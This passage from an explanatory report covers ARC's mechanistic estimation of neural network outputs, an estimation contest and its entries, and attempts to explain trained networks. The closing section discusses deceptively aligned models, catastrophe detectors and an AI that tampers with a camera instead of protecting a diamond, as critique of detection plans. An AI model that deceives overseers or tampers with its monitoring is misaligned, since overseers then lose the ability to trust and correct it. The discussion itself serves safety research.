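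| 8 | Worse once $K$ reaches 4 |

With a single hidden layer, the method is exact, because the values entering the only ReLU are truly Gaussian.

The researchers also tested a stronger baseline, quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10, much less than the new algorithms did in the shallower networks. The new algorithms' advantage over sampling was even larger for rare outputs.

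As the theory predicts, the error also fell roughly in proportion to $1/n^K$ once the width $n$ was large. The algorithms did badly on narrow networks, and increasing $K$ could make their estimates worse.

Two other activation functions, GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and tanh, gave similar results. For these, the algorithm calculates the one-dimensional Gaussian averages as a weighted sum of the function's values at 100 chosen points. Wu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is arguably not sample-free, and hence not mechanistic. It makes little practical difference, since the 100 points are inputs to a single activation function and not to the network.

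All of these comparisons count arithmetic operations, leaving out repeated work that better code could avoid. For example, a covariance matrix contains the same number at positions $(i, j)$ and $(j, i)$, and higher cumulants contain many more copies. For the most computationally intensive step of the basic algorithm at $K = 4$, the count is only about 16 percent of the operations that the existing code performs.

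When measured by running time on Nvidia B200 chips, the algorithms still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but they generally did less well than in the operation counts. ARC says they often lose to sampling on running time. Most of that time is spent on a small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in unoptimized Python. They expect better code to bring running time much closer to the operation count. That is plausible, because matrix multiplications dominate the count and chips perform those efficiently, but so far the hundredfold saving applies only to the number of operations.

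### Training a network without sampling

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so a developer could use them for training. This method, called mechanistic training, adjusts the weights to lower a loss estimate calculated from the weights instead of one measured on a batch of random examples.

Wu and colleagues tried this on distillation, in which a student network learns to copy a teacher. The teacher had random weights and hidden layers of width 16, and the student had hidden layers of width 8. Both had four hidden layers. The loss was the average squared difference between their outputs. For an output $A$ of the teacher and the corresponding output $B$ of the student, this is

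$$\mathbb{E}[(A-B)^2] = (\mathbb{E}[A] - \mathbb{E}[B])^2 + \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

Every term on the right is a mean, a variance or a covariance, so $K = 2$ is enough to estimate the loss. The researchers got the covariance between the two networks by combining them into one larger network that feeds the same input to both halves.

They trained the student for 256 steps. For comparison, they also trained it in the ordinary way with batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as many operations per step. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Mechanistic distillation worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

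The researchers suggest two reasons. First, the student's weights stop being random as it learns, and the method only has good guarantees for random weights. Second, a batch of random inputs gives a noisy estimate of the loss, but the noise differs from step to step and tends to cancel over many steps. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so its errors add up.

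The experiment shows that training on a mechanistic estimate is possible. It provides little evidence about how well the approach would work at scale, because both networks were tiny and the method works best in wide ones. The researchers kept the teacher small because learning to copy a much larger random network can be hard in itself. Fischer and colleagues had already used a similar method in 2022 to train small models on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, though they concentrated on means and covariances.

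### Why the weights have to be random

Random weights justify nearly every shortcut in the algorithm. Activations are close to Gaussian because each neuron adds up many small contributions with unrelated weights. Covariances between different neurons are small because positive and negative weights mostly cancel. The full trace can replace thousands of separate cumulants because, with random weights, all neurons in a layer are statistically alike.

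These conditions fail in the two-neuron example. The last neuron had only two inputs, which were strongly correlated, and treating their difference as Gaussian made the estimate 27 percent too high. Training could easily produce a similar neuron in a wide network by giving large weights to two related neurons and almost none to the rest. A width of 256, or even 10,000, would then not make the Gaussian approximation more accurate for that neuron.

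ARC expects that some higher-order cumulants will matter much more in a trained network than in a random one. Tracking all of them would take far too much computation, so the estimator would need an explanation that indicates which ones to keep. Doing this would go far beyond the present results. According to Wu and colleagues, ARC's general conjecture would imply that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

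The theorems also guarantee accuracy only on average over random weights, so they don't rule out large errors on a network that training has selected from an enormous number of possibilities.

### How error grows with depth

Even with random weights, the method gets worse as networks get deeper. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, as a fraction of the output's variance, is at most

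$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ is a constant that depends only on $K$. At $K = 4$, doubling the number of layers would multiply this bound by 16. The conjecture rests on a heuristic analysis, and experiments at width 256 roughly agree with it when $L$ is large.

A likely reason is that departures from a Gaussian accumulate. Each ReLU distorts the distribution, and the next weight matrix removes most of the distortion by mixing the neurons. The rest passes into the next layer, which adds more distortion. The algorithm also starts each layer from estimated cumulants, so errors in those estimates carry forward.

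Sampling doesn't have this problem because it runs each input through the real network. The number of samples needed for a given relative error is the same for 12 layers as for 2. The compute required for sampling grows in proportion to depth, while that of the factorized algorithm grows with the square of depth.

For any fixed depth, cumulant propagation still outperforms sampling if the network is wide enough. But if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width, $L/n$ does not shrink, and nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling. Wu and colleagues believe it is possible to develop a sample-free algorithm whose error does not increase with depth. ARC has since opened a public contest on estimating random networks.

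## An open contest between sampling and reading the weights

In May 2026, ARC and AIcrowd, a platform that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Contestants estimate the average activations of random ReLU networks. They may use white-box methods, which use a network's weights, black-box methods, which only run the network and look at its outputs, or a mixture. The contest is the main outside test of ARC's methods. ARC wrote in its announcement that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely, as its own algorithms for wide networks do.

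### Rules and network shapes

Each entry is a program that reads the weights of a random network and estimates the average value of every neuron, over standard Gaussian inputs. Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. The grader takes the mean squared error (MSE) of the estimates and, in the two main phases, calculates

$$\text{score} = \text{MSE} \times \max\left(0.1,\ \frac{C}{B}\right),$$

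where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations used and $B$ is the budget. Lower scores are better. If a program exceeds the budget on some network, the grader replaces its estimates for that network with zeros.

The error of plain Monte Carlo sampling is inversely proportional to the number of runs, so its score is the same whether it uses the whole budget or a tenth of it. A method with a sixth of that score is therefore about six times as efficient.

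| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Layers ÷ width | Operation budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Smaller than in Phase 1 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

In both main phases the budget pays for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

The prizes are $50,000 for Phase 1 and $100,000 for Phase 2. Of the Phase 2 money, AIcrowd planned to award $80,000 for the three best scores, measured on new networks that no contestant has seen. The remaining $20,000, and $10,000 of the Phase 1 money, is for the best algorithmic contribution. The score prizes don't favor sampling or other methods, but ARC awards the algorithmic prize at its discretion, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favor mechanistic methods over heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants and opaque code written by language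 models.

### A strong sampling entry in Phase 1

The best-performing methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

*A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by a contestant with the username skibidi toilet (2026), describes one strong entry, which runs the network on 66,048 carefully chosen inputs. The contest networks have no biases (constants added at each neuron), so doubling an input doubles every activation. A neuron's average activation over Gaussian inputs therefore equals its average over the unit sphere multiplied by the average length of a Gaussian input, 15.98 in 256 dimensions. Using the exact average length removes the noise from random input lengths.

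The next step is to choose the points on the sphere. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and the average of $x^4$ over a circle of radius 1 is 3/8. The four points where the axes meet the circle give an average of 1/2. If we add the four points halfway between them, where $x^4$ is 1/4, the average becomes

$$\frac{1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}}{8} = \frac{3}{8},$$

which is exactly right. The entry does the same in 256 dimensions with 129 sets of perpendicular axes, arranged so that any two axes from different sets meet at the same angle, about 86 degrees. Both ends of every axis make $2 \times 129 \times 256 = 66{,}048$ points, and their average is exact for every polynomial of degree 5 or less. A ReLU network is not a polynomial, and the author estimates that about 64 percent of the variation in its output is too fine for these points to average exactly.

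The entry then corrects the first two layers. A first-layer neuron with weights $w$ has an average activation of exactly $\lVert w \rVert / \sqrt{2\pi}$, so the program shifts the neuron's values to have that mean. It also calculates the true variance of each number entering the second ReLU and rescales those numbers to match. When skibidi toilet deliberately added a 0.195 percent error to these variances, the final squared error became 4.2 times larger.

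The program then runs the points through the remaining layers. It saves operations by skipping neurons that almost never switch on and by using a faster way of multiplying matrices. The two corrections are mechanistic, but the entry as a whole is still sampling by ARC's rule, because its estimate depends on the rest of the sphere resembling the points it has checked.

The author's own measurements for this shape, 256 wide and 32 layers deep, are:

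| Method | MSE | Share of the budget used |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere points with exact corrections | $2.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | 41% |
| Cumulant propagation, $K = 2$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.8% |
| Cumulant propagation, $K = 3$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 304% |

The third-order method has 28 times the error of the sphere points, and it is ineligible because it needs three times the permitted operations. These are a contestant's figures for a rival method, but sampling also did better in other entries. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a mechanistic estimator, based on the paper by Wu and colleagues, that scored about $1.65 \times 10^{-6}$. The same team's sampling entry scored $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$, which is 18 times better. That entry also corrected its sampled result with an analytic calculation of the first nine layers, which lowered the error by about 18 percent.

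jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, reviews these and other write-ups. They are a selected sample, because contestants had little reason to publish a winning method while the contest was still running. The review reports that two entries with extraordinarily low scores, which no published technique could explain, disappeared from the public ranking when AIcrowd rescored it. The new leader had an error of $3.6 \times 10^{-8}$, less than a quarter of the lowest error in any write-up the review covers, and its author had not explained how it worked. So there is good evidence that sampling beat the documented cumulant methods in Phase 1, but the leading method is unknown.

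### How strong a baseline is plain sampling?

ARC measured its tenfold to hundredfold advantage at four hidden layers against plain Monte Carlo. The contest gives an idea of how much a determined person can improve that baseline.

Plain sampling scored $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$ on the public Phase 1 networks. The sphere-point entry scored $1.07 \times 10^{-7}$ on its author's test networks, so it was about six times as efficient. Better-placed points account for a factor of about 2.3, and most of the rest comes from doing each run with less than half the usual operations. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, by another contestant, skye_nygaard (2026), uses the same kind of points and reports a 4.2-fold improvement. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, another Phase 1 write-up, describes adjusting a random sample so that its covariances exactly match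 those of the input distribution, which halved the error with almost no extra computation.

Plain Monte Carlo is therefore a weak baseline. If sampling can be made six times as efficient at four layers too, ARC's lead there would shrink to a factor of about 2 to 17, well short of a hundredfold saving. The improvement might be larger or smaller at four layers than at 32, and cumulant methods can also use faster matrix multiplication. The quasi-Monte Carlo baseline that ARC tested lacked the exact corrections and the faster arithmetic.

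The matching sampling principle also covers improved sampling methods, so methods that read the weights should be compared with the strongest available sampler. A constant factor of six doesn't count against the principle, but it matters to a developer choosing a method.

The gains from choosing better points also seem limited. jamesrahenry describes another contestant's proof that, for infinitely wide networks of this depth, no fixed set of 66,048 points with non-negative weights can beat these by more than about 0.02 percent. Large further gains would need a different kind of method, such as one that chooses or weights its points according to the particular network. Such a method would first have to learn something about the network, which would make sampling harder to distinguish from white-box estimation.

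### Wider and shallower networks in Phase 2

For Phase 2, the organizers made the networks four times wider and half as deep. AIcrowd says they did this to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. The change divides $L/n$ by 8, so the error bound that Wu and colleagues conjectured, which is proportional to $(L/n)^K$, falls by a factor of 512 for $K = 3$.

The published third-order algorithm would still have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 compute budget, according to *Everything we tried*, by the one-person team 504aldo. The contestant reorganized the calculation to use a quarter of the budget. The algorithm keeps a separate record of the non-Gaussian structure that each ReLU layer introduces, and carries every record forward through the later layers. Older records are simpler, so the program can compress them, but keeping only the four or five most recent made the error about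 6 to 14 times larger. Another change halved the error. The program estimates part of the fourth-order cumulants from the covariances instead of tracking them in full, using a constant for each layer that 504aldo fitted on eight public networks.

The resulting entry had an error of $2.13 \times 10^{-8}$ and ranked about tenth on September 10. The table compares the cumulant methods in both phases with plain sampling that uses the same number of operations, to show how the network's shape matters. The last column is scaled from plain sampling's error at the full budget, which is $6.47 \times 10^{-7}$ for the first shape and about $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$ for the second.

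| Network | Method | MSE | Plain sampling at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 32 | Cumulants, $K = 2$ | $6.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $8.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 256 × 32 | Cumulants, $K = 3$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.1 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 1,024 × 16 | Means and covariances only | $3.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.1 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 1,024 × 16 | 504aldo's third-order method | $2.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ |

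On the deeper, narrower networks, the second-order method performs about as well as plain Monte Carlo sampling, and the third-order method does worse than sampling by a factor of 34. On the wider, shallower networks, the third-order method outperforms plain sampling by a factor of more than 200. It would still outperform a sampler six times as efficient by a factor of about 37.

jamesrahenry also measured where the advantage changes hands, comparing a simple analytic method with plain sampling at equal cost. The analytic method won at 12 layers for every width tested. The depth at which sampling caught up was below 24 layers for width 64, about 32 for width 256, and at least 48 for width 1,024. These comparisons allowed sampling only twice as many runs as the network had neurons in a layer, or 512 runs at width 256. With a larger budget sampling keeps improving, while the analytic method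 needs higher-order cumulants to do so.

Some contestants combined the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an early Phase 2 entry that averages the two kinds of estimate, giving three quarters of the weight to covariance propagation and one quarter to sampling. It scored about 25 percent better than its baseline. If a sampling estimate has squared error $V$, an analytic estimate has squared error $M$, and their errors are unrelated, the best weighted average has squared error

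$$\frac{VM}{V + M}.$$

Combining the two estimates halves the error when they are equally accurate. When $M = 28V$, as for the third-order method in Phase 1, it reduces the error by only about 3 percent, even if the analytic estimate takes no compute.

On September 10 the Phase 2 leaders had slightly lower errors than 504aldo and used about 15 percent of the budget. Their methods were unknown, but they probably did not use sampling alone, because plain sampling would have needed at least 60 times the full budget to reach the same accuracy.

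AIcrowd set October 17, 2026 as the deadline for Phase 2, and a participant in its forum said the winners would be announced on November 15. A web search found no official results for either phase, including the prizes for algorithmic contributions. The leaderboard positions above are therefore provisional, and some public scores may be inflated because contestants could tune their programs to the public networks.

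If a cumulant method wins Phase 2, that will support ARC's expectation for networks much wider than they are deep. It won't reverse the Phase 1 result, because the organizers chose the new network shape after seeing that sampling had done better on the old one. Phase 1 doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms. But outsiders worked for weeks in Phase 1 on the case that ARC's theory leaves open, where depth is a sizable fraction of width, and no documented mechanistic method came close to the best samplers.

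### Language models as contestants

ARC also held the contest because progress on this problem now has a clear numerical measure, which lets language models try out changes and keep those that improve the score. ARC encouraged contestants to use these models, though it was unsure whether it could draw general lessons from code written mainly by one.

According to the contestant 504aldo, Anthropic's Claude wrote every line of the estimator, while 504aldo chose the directions and checked the measurements. The write-up lists 25 failed ideas, with a measurement or a reason for each. 504aldo also acknowledges that nobody has validated an explanation of why the fitted constants work. Claude's contribution is some evidence that models can help improve ARC's algorithms, but ARC's program depends on explanations, so a rule that works for unknown reasons is of limited use to it.

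### Random weights and trained ones

All the contest networks have random weights, so the contest tests the estimator and not the search for explanations. A good entry can also rely on facts that hold only for random networks. For example, skibidi toilet points out that the sphere-point method depends on the absence of biases, and that its accuracy and its rules for skipping neurons would need new measurements on trained networks.

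Training would probably hurt cumulant methods more than sampling. Plain sampling is unbiased whatever the weights are, and we can estimate its error from the spread of the outputs. A cumulant method that drops high-order terms could be badly wrong on a trained network, with no sign of the error in the calculation.

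## Finding explanations for trained networks

A trained network needs an explanation, unlike a random one, because training has selected its weights. ARC's second bet is that finding this explanation is tractable. In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, Christiano presents this as a bet that explaining an interesting behavior should not be much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have both found and explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand. Gradient descent, which trains a network by adjusting its weights step by step, now finds much more complex behaviors. Christiano hopes that it can also find their explanations, though he puts the odds at less than even.

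### Scoring an explanation in bits

An automated search needs a score that ranks one explanation above another. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes the following:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has 1 bit of surprise and ten heads in a row have 10. The first term counts how often something in the explanation worked out by chance. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still is if we accept the explanation.

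ARC's example is a boolean circuit that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight input values. Its upper and lower halves are each a tree of seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates on some of the wires. Both halves take the same eight inputs, and a final OR gate combines their outputs.

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is like a coin flip, so the surprise is 256 bits. We can then look for patterns:

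1. The final gate is an OR. This costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(4/3) \approx 106.25$ bits.
2. The NOT gates follow a rule. If we pair each wire in the upper half with its counterpart in the lower half, exactly one wire of each pair has a NOT gate in the first layer, and both or neither have one in later layers. Checking 15 pairs costs 15 bits. The halves now tend to disagree. The correlation between counterparts starts at −1 and halves with each layer, reaching −1/8 at the final gate. The chance that both halves are FALSE falls from 1/4 to 7/32, which leaves $256 \log_2(32/25) \approx 91.17$ bits.
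3. Wherever the upper half has an AND gate, the lower half has an OR gate, and vice versa. Checking seven pairs costs 7 bits. The lower half is therefore the exact negation of the upper half. Since a statement or its negation is always true, no surprise remains.

| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
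| The final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates as well | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates as well | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation happens to be a proof, but the first two are not, and the score treats them all alike.

To decide when to stop looking, ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the object. The circuit's designer chose the upper half at random and then copied its negation, which fixed about 23 binary choices, so there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a trained network, the corresponding number is the bits of optimization that training used to select the weights. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is that low. If the network has memorized a list of facts, a lookup table may be the best explanation.

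The third row of the table shows a difficulty for an automated search. Noticing the NOT gates takes 15 bits and saves only slightly more than 15, but the next step would not save 84 without it. A search that makes one small change at a time could easily stop there. ARC planned to minimize this score by gradient descent, which works best when each step gives a visible improvement.

### Why proofs fail on a small transformer

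ARC also funded an experiment that used actual proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 copies of a very small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The copies started from different random points and reached an average accuracy of 99.92 percent.

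The network gives each of the four numbers an attention weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so the largest number usually dominates the output.

The researchers used this account to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations its program performs. The brute-force proof runs the network on all $64^4$ (about 17 million) sequences. A shorter "cubic" proof shows that it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers, of which there are roughly $64^3$. "Sub-cubic" proofs use the full account of the mechanism and check even fewer cases.

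| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without a trick for bounding sums | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder bound on one component | $2^{21}$ | 0.0003% |

Understanding part of the mechanism makes the proof about four million times shorter while lowering the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues also found that among proofs of equal length, the guarantee tended to be better for the copies that fitted their explanation more closely. Researchers can therefore use compact proofs to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes standards for research on the internals of networks, presents such proofs as a test of both accuracy and simplicity.

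The guarantees get worse because every simplification leaves a small error, and a proof has to cover the case where the errors combine in the worst possible way. A hundred errors of size 1 with unrelated signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it shows that the errors can't all have the same sign. In the transformer, one pattern accounts for nearly all of how the network assigns attention, and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Approximating the combined calculation by that pattern alone introduces little error. But when the researchers approximated each matrix in the calculation separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless.

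The presumption of independence is meant to solve this kind of problem. Gabriel Wu, then visiting ARC, wrote a heuristic estimator for the same network. It roughly follows the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimator's results were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' bounds were. This is a weak test, because a guaranteed minimum is supposed to be below the true value. ARC's later standard, sampling, is much harder to beat.

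### Networks with fewer than 1,500 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in early 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. They perform simple algorithmic tasks on inputs with a known distribution, so their accuracy doesn't depend on facts about the outside world. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. To explain one of them, ARC has to estimate its accuracy from its weights.

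These networks are recurrent, which means that they read the numbers one at a time and update a list of $d$ hidden values $h$ after each:

$$h_{t+1} = \text{ReLU}\big(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\big).$$

After the network reads the last number, a third matrix $W^{oh}$ turns the hidden values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. A network that reads $n$ numbers has $d + d^2 + nd$ weights.

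| Hidden values | Numbers read | Weights | Accuracy | Explained? | Estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Yes | Much more efficient |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less | About as efficient |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | No | No competitive estimate |

ARC's analysis of the smallest network also let it build a perfect version by hand, with the weights

$$W^{hi} = \begin{pmatrix} +1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{hh} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & +1 \\ +1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W^{oh} = \begin{pmatrix} +1 & -1 \\ -1 & +1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

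Suppose the input is 3 and then 5. After the first number, the hidden values are (3, 0), because ReLU replaces −3 with 0. After the second, they are (2, 0), and the scores are (2, −2). The first position has the higher score, which is correct because 3 is the second-largest of the two numbers. If the input is 5 and then 3, the hidden values are (5, 0) and then (0, 2), and the second position has the higher score.

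The trained network does nearly the same thing. If we plot the two inputs as a point in the plane, the difference between the scores is $a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$, with different positive values of $a_0$ and $a_1$ in each of six wedges. The correct answer changes along the diagonal, where the inputs are equal. In the two wedges that contain the diagonal, $a_0$ and $a_1$ should be equal, but they differ by about one part in $2^{11}$. The network therefore switches its answer slightly off the diagonal, and it is wrong in the sliver between. That sliver covers about

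$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

of the plane, which is very close to the measured error rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to achieve the same accuracy.

The total surprise is about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for which coefficient is larger in the other four wedges, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC says this plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, so the claim of full understanding is less exact than it may seem from the 40-bit figure.

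Checking every region separately would not work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with sequence length. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. This roughly matched sampling, but ARC is less sure that it fully understands the network.

The network with 432 weights is too complex for this method, so the researchers looked for hidden values with a recognizable meaning. They found that neuron 2 approximately holds the largest number before the latest one, and that neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Neurons 1 and 6 each calculate the maximum without one particular recent number, minus the latest number. These leave-one-out maxima are useful because omitting the largest number changes the maximum to the second-largest, while omitting any other number leaves it unchanged.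 ARC used all ten of them to build a network by hand that is more accurate than the trained one, at 99 percent.

But ARC could not explain why the trained network is right 95.3 percent of the time rather than, say, 90 or 99 percent. It had useful descriptions of only five of the 16 hidden neurons. Most of the others have many strong connections, and the small errors in each approximate description matter more as the neurons get more complex. ARC says an estimate as good as sampling would be a major research breakthrough.

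Sampling takes very little compute here. Running the network on a thousand random inputs takes about three million multiplications and gives its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. ARC has challenged other researchers to match sampling on this network. Since a single estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding random noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered copies.

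Several readers have tried to interpret the network. One fitted four of the neurons with simple formulas based on the two largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another used the fact that the network is linear once we know which neurons are switched on at each step. An ARC researcher asked the second reader to use the analysis to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them.

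A commenter on *Returning to ARC* claims to have calculated the accuracy exactly from the weights, getting 0.953019, which matches the sampled value to six decimal places. The code is private, so others can't easily check the claim. The close match is suspicious, because random sampling would need more than 100 billion inputs to be that precise. The commenter may instead have sorted the errors in a particular sample, which would not be a mechanistic estimate.

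In the same discussion, Christiano wrote that ARC cannot yet succeed even for the simplest networks and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. The goal is demanding because ARC wants an algorithm that finds explanations by itself and can handle larger networks by using more compute. It regards its manual analyses as a warm-up.

### A network with one trained layer

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center also worked on a network partway between random and fully trained. The network has one very wide hidden layer. Its first layer of weights is random, and gradient descent trains only the second layer to make the output match a target function. The estimator has to satisfy the matching sampling principle for any second-layer weights, and a separate algorithm has to produce the explanation from the full training record.

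ARC doesn't expect Wu and colleagues' cumulant propagation to work here, because the high-order cumulants it drops could be the largest ones if the second-layer weights are badly chosen.

ARC instead approximates the number entering the final activation function by a polynomial in the inputs, written in terms of Hermite polynomials. With a single Gaussian input and two terms, this is

$$f(x) = a_1 x + a_2 (x^2 - 1).$$

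The variance of $f$ is then $a_1^2 + 2a_2^2$, and its third cumulant is $6a_1^2 a_2 + 8a_2^3$. In general, every cumulant is a sum of products of the coefficients. With many inputs, the coefficients of each degree form a large table, called a tensor. Each product then becomes a sum over the ways of linking entries in several tensors, and there are infinitely many of these sums to add up.

The tensors serve as the explanation. They fit within the permitted length if the sampling budget is smaller than the width of the hidden layer, and ARC believes an algorithm could learn them in parallel with training. ARC had not fully solved the problem of approximating the infinite sum. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate the sum in the time allowed. For a layer that is merely large, ARC needed faster ways to calculate the terms and identify the negligible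 ones. Even with those, it thought the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

In this case the explanation seemed easier to find than to use, which is mildly encouraging for the second bet. But when only the last layer learns, training only sets the weight of each of a fixed set of random hidden neurons. It can't build one mechanism on top of another, as it can in a deeper network, so the result is weak evidence about how easy explanations would be to find in deeper networks.

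### Recording training and compressing the weights

In 2024 ARC outlined a method for larger networks. It would start with a generic explanation with many adjustable parameters, such as a model of how the network's activations vary. Gradient descent would then adjust these parameters to reduce the total surprise while the network itself is being trained. This would help with obfuscated weights and let the explanation account for how training selected the weights, including any hidden backdoor.

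That plan left open what the explanation should look like. The Alignment Research Center now thinks the best way to describe structure is probably some form of compression. One candidate for measuring a string's structure is sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member. This is a better candidate than Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the string, because completely random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity.

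For example, suppose every second bit of a 1,000-bit string is 0 and the rest are coin flips. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is about 500 bits, since there is no shorter way to record the coin flips. Its sophistication is much lower, because "every second bit is 0" describes all its structure, and the string is otherwise typical of those that fit the description.

Similarly, a trained network's weights look very unusual compared with independent random numbers, but they might be a typical draw from some more structured distribution. If an explanation specified that distribution, the estimator could treat the weights as a random draw from it. This would turn a hard problem about one network into a problem about random networks, where ARC has had most of its success.

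A short description is not necessarily useful. AlphaZero learned to play board games by playing against itself, without data from human games, so the rules, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights. But to get the weights from this description, we would have to repeat the whole training process. ARC suggests that the explanation might also need a series of longer programs, each of which takes less time to run.

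The two ideas may be closely related, since a record of training also describes a process that produces the network, but ARC says it doesn't fully understand this connection. ARC also says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case, so the plan has no worked example showing that its steps work together.

### Whether an explanation would include deception

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very skeptical of its plans. One of his main objections concerns what an explanation should cover. The search for explanations has a limited budget, some fraction of the cost of training, and a large network has far more regularities than such a search could explain. (Some of them, such as "Obama" following "Barack", are facts about the world that nobody could derive from the weights.)

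Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but hasn't learned a theory that connects the two. An explanation that derived both from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search that rewards such connections could work out physics the model never learned and run out of compute before it reached anything relevant to deception. One could limit the search to what the model knows, but Matolcsi doubts that this can be made precise. He thinks the question of what a network understands makes no sense for a small network that finds the second-largest number.

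Training has a similar problem, because a network has too few weights to memorize everything. Gradient descent solves it by keeping whatever reduces the loss, and one might hope a search for explanations could do the same. Matolcsi objects that such a search would miss deceptive alignment, because including the deception would neither help explain the model's performance in training nor make the explanation simpler. The search would have to reliably include the deception in the explanation while leaving out countless other details that are just as irrelevant to performance.

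ARC considered attaching a slow but trustworthy catastrophe detector to the model and explaining why the detector almost never raises an alarm. The search could then focus on the parts of the model that affect the detector. Matolcsi says ARC had no method for working backward through the detector to identify those parts. He also points out that most of the computation in training a language model goes into predicting the next word of ordinary text. The explanation would have to be built during that stage, before developers had trained the behavior they cared about, and still be general enough to explain that behavior later.

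Another of Matolcsi's objections is about explanations that refer to goals. We expect to find food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. Some explanations of an AI's behavior would probably need this kind of reasoning. But "the AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond in the vault" fits both an AI that protects the diamond and one that tampers with the camera. Matolcsi never found out how ARC would decide how much of this reasoning to allow.

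Hilton largely agreed that the plan was daunting. He thought the best case for the research was the more limited goal of developing a formal framework for heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks. He thought this would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's particular plans for it failed. That defense is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the objection about deception.

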